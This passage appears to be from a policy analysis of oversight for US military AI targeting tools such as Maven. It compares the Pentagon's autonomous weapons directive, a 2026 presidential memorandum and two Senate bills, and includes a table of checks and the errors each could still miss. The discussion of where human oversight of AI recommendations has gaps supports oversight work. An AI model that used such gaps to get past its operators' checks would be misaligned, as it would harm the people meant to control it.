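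The directive applies only to weapons. Maven finds and recommends targets but does not fire at them, so much of it probably falls outside the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that AI in the Iran war was already automating or advising on steps before and after the weapon fired, which are hard to cover with a policy built around the weapon. The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", also has no agreed definition.

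The directive treats false stops sensibly, since it defines reducing the risk of failure as bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not as never engaging a target. But it doesn't require a minimum catch rate or a test with planted errors, so a programme could comply without learning how many strikes on wrong targets its operators would stop.

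Parts of the directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews afterwards. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risk that a rapid update could pose to American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if the new version shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgement.

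Two Senate bills from the same month would add requirements. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify certain autonomous weapons before use. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. The table lists each rebuilt check with the nearest requirement in the directive or the bills.

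| Rebuilt check | Nearest requirement | Where it appears | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input limits | The weapon stops or consults the operator if it cannot stay within its set time and area | Department of Defense | A wrong location inside the area |
| Block on stale records | Operators see how good and how complete the data are | U.S. Senate (Schiff) | A strike on old data that an operator saw and accepted |
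| Second source | A commander reviews any major expansion of the targets or the area | U.S. Senate (Schiff) | An error in a record that the commander also relies on |
| Readback of intent | Displays show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system | Department of Defense | A misunderstanding between two headquarters |
| Dissent flag | Operators can report unreliable systems or poor displays without reprisal | U.S. Senate (Kelly) | A doubt about one particular target |
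| Seeded-error test | An independent team attacks the system by jamming, deception and other means | U.S. Senate (Kelly) | An honest mistake in the data |

Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would set design and record-keeping rules for any AI capability the Pentagon uses. But it would require certification, and with it retesting after significant software updates, only for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. This leaves a gap for software like Maven, since a program that recommends 1,000 targets to a person would not need a certificate, however little time that person had to review them.

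The bill's incident database would cover such a program. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. The database would begin to count caught errors, which accident reports omit. It could not give a full catch rate, because people report only the errors they notice, but it would show which kinds of mistakes to plant in a test.

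ARI would require certification before the Pentagon signs a contract. Each system would come with a document listing gaps in its training data, known ways it fails, and uses it isn't certified for. ARI gives the example of Maven's image recognition, which was trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine until it was given local images. The document could usefully include catch rates for each kind of planted error. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, demands that senior officials who accept the risk of automated proportionality assessments understand how accurate those assessments are, and the catch rates would help them do so.

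Some of this may become law. According to LawAI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 already tells the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and a seeded-error test could become part of that. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of Kelly's bill into its draft for 2027, including a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills troops need to keep. The House committee's version was less specific, and Liang considered the Senate text's chances uncertain.

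The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that these systems work in realistic conditions. In the same year's budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. With a third of its funding, the office would struggle to repeat a test of 3,000 targets every time a supplier changed the model.
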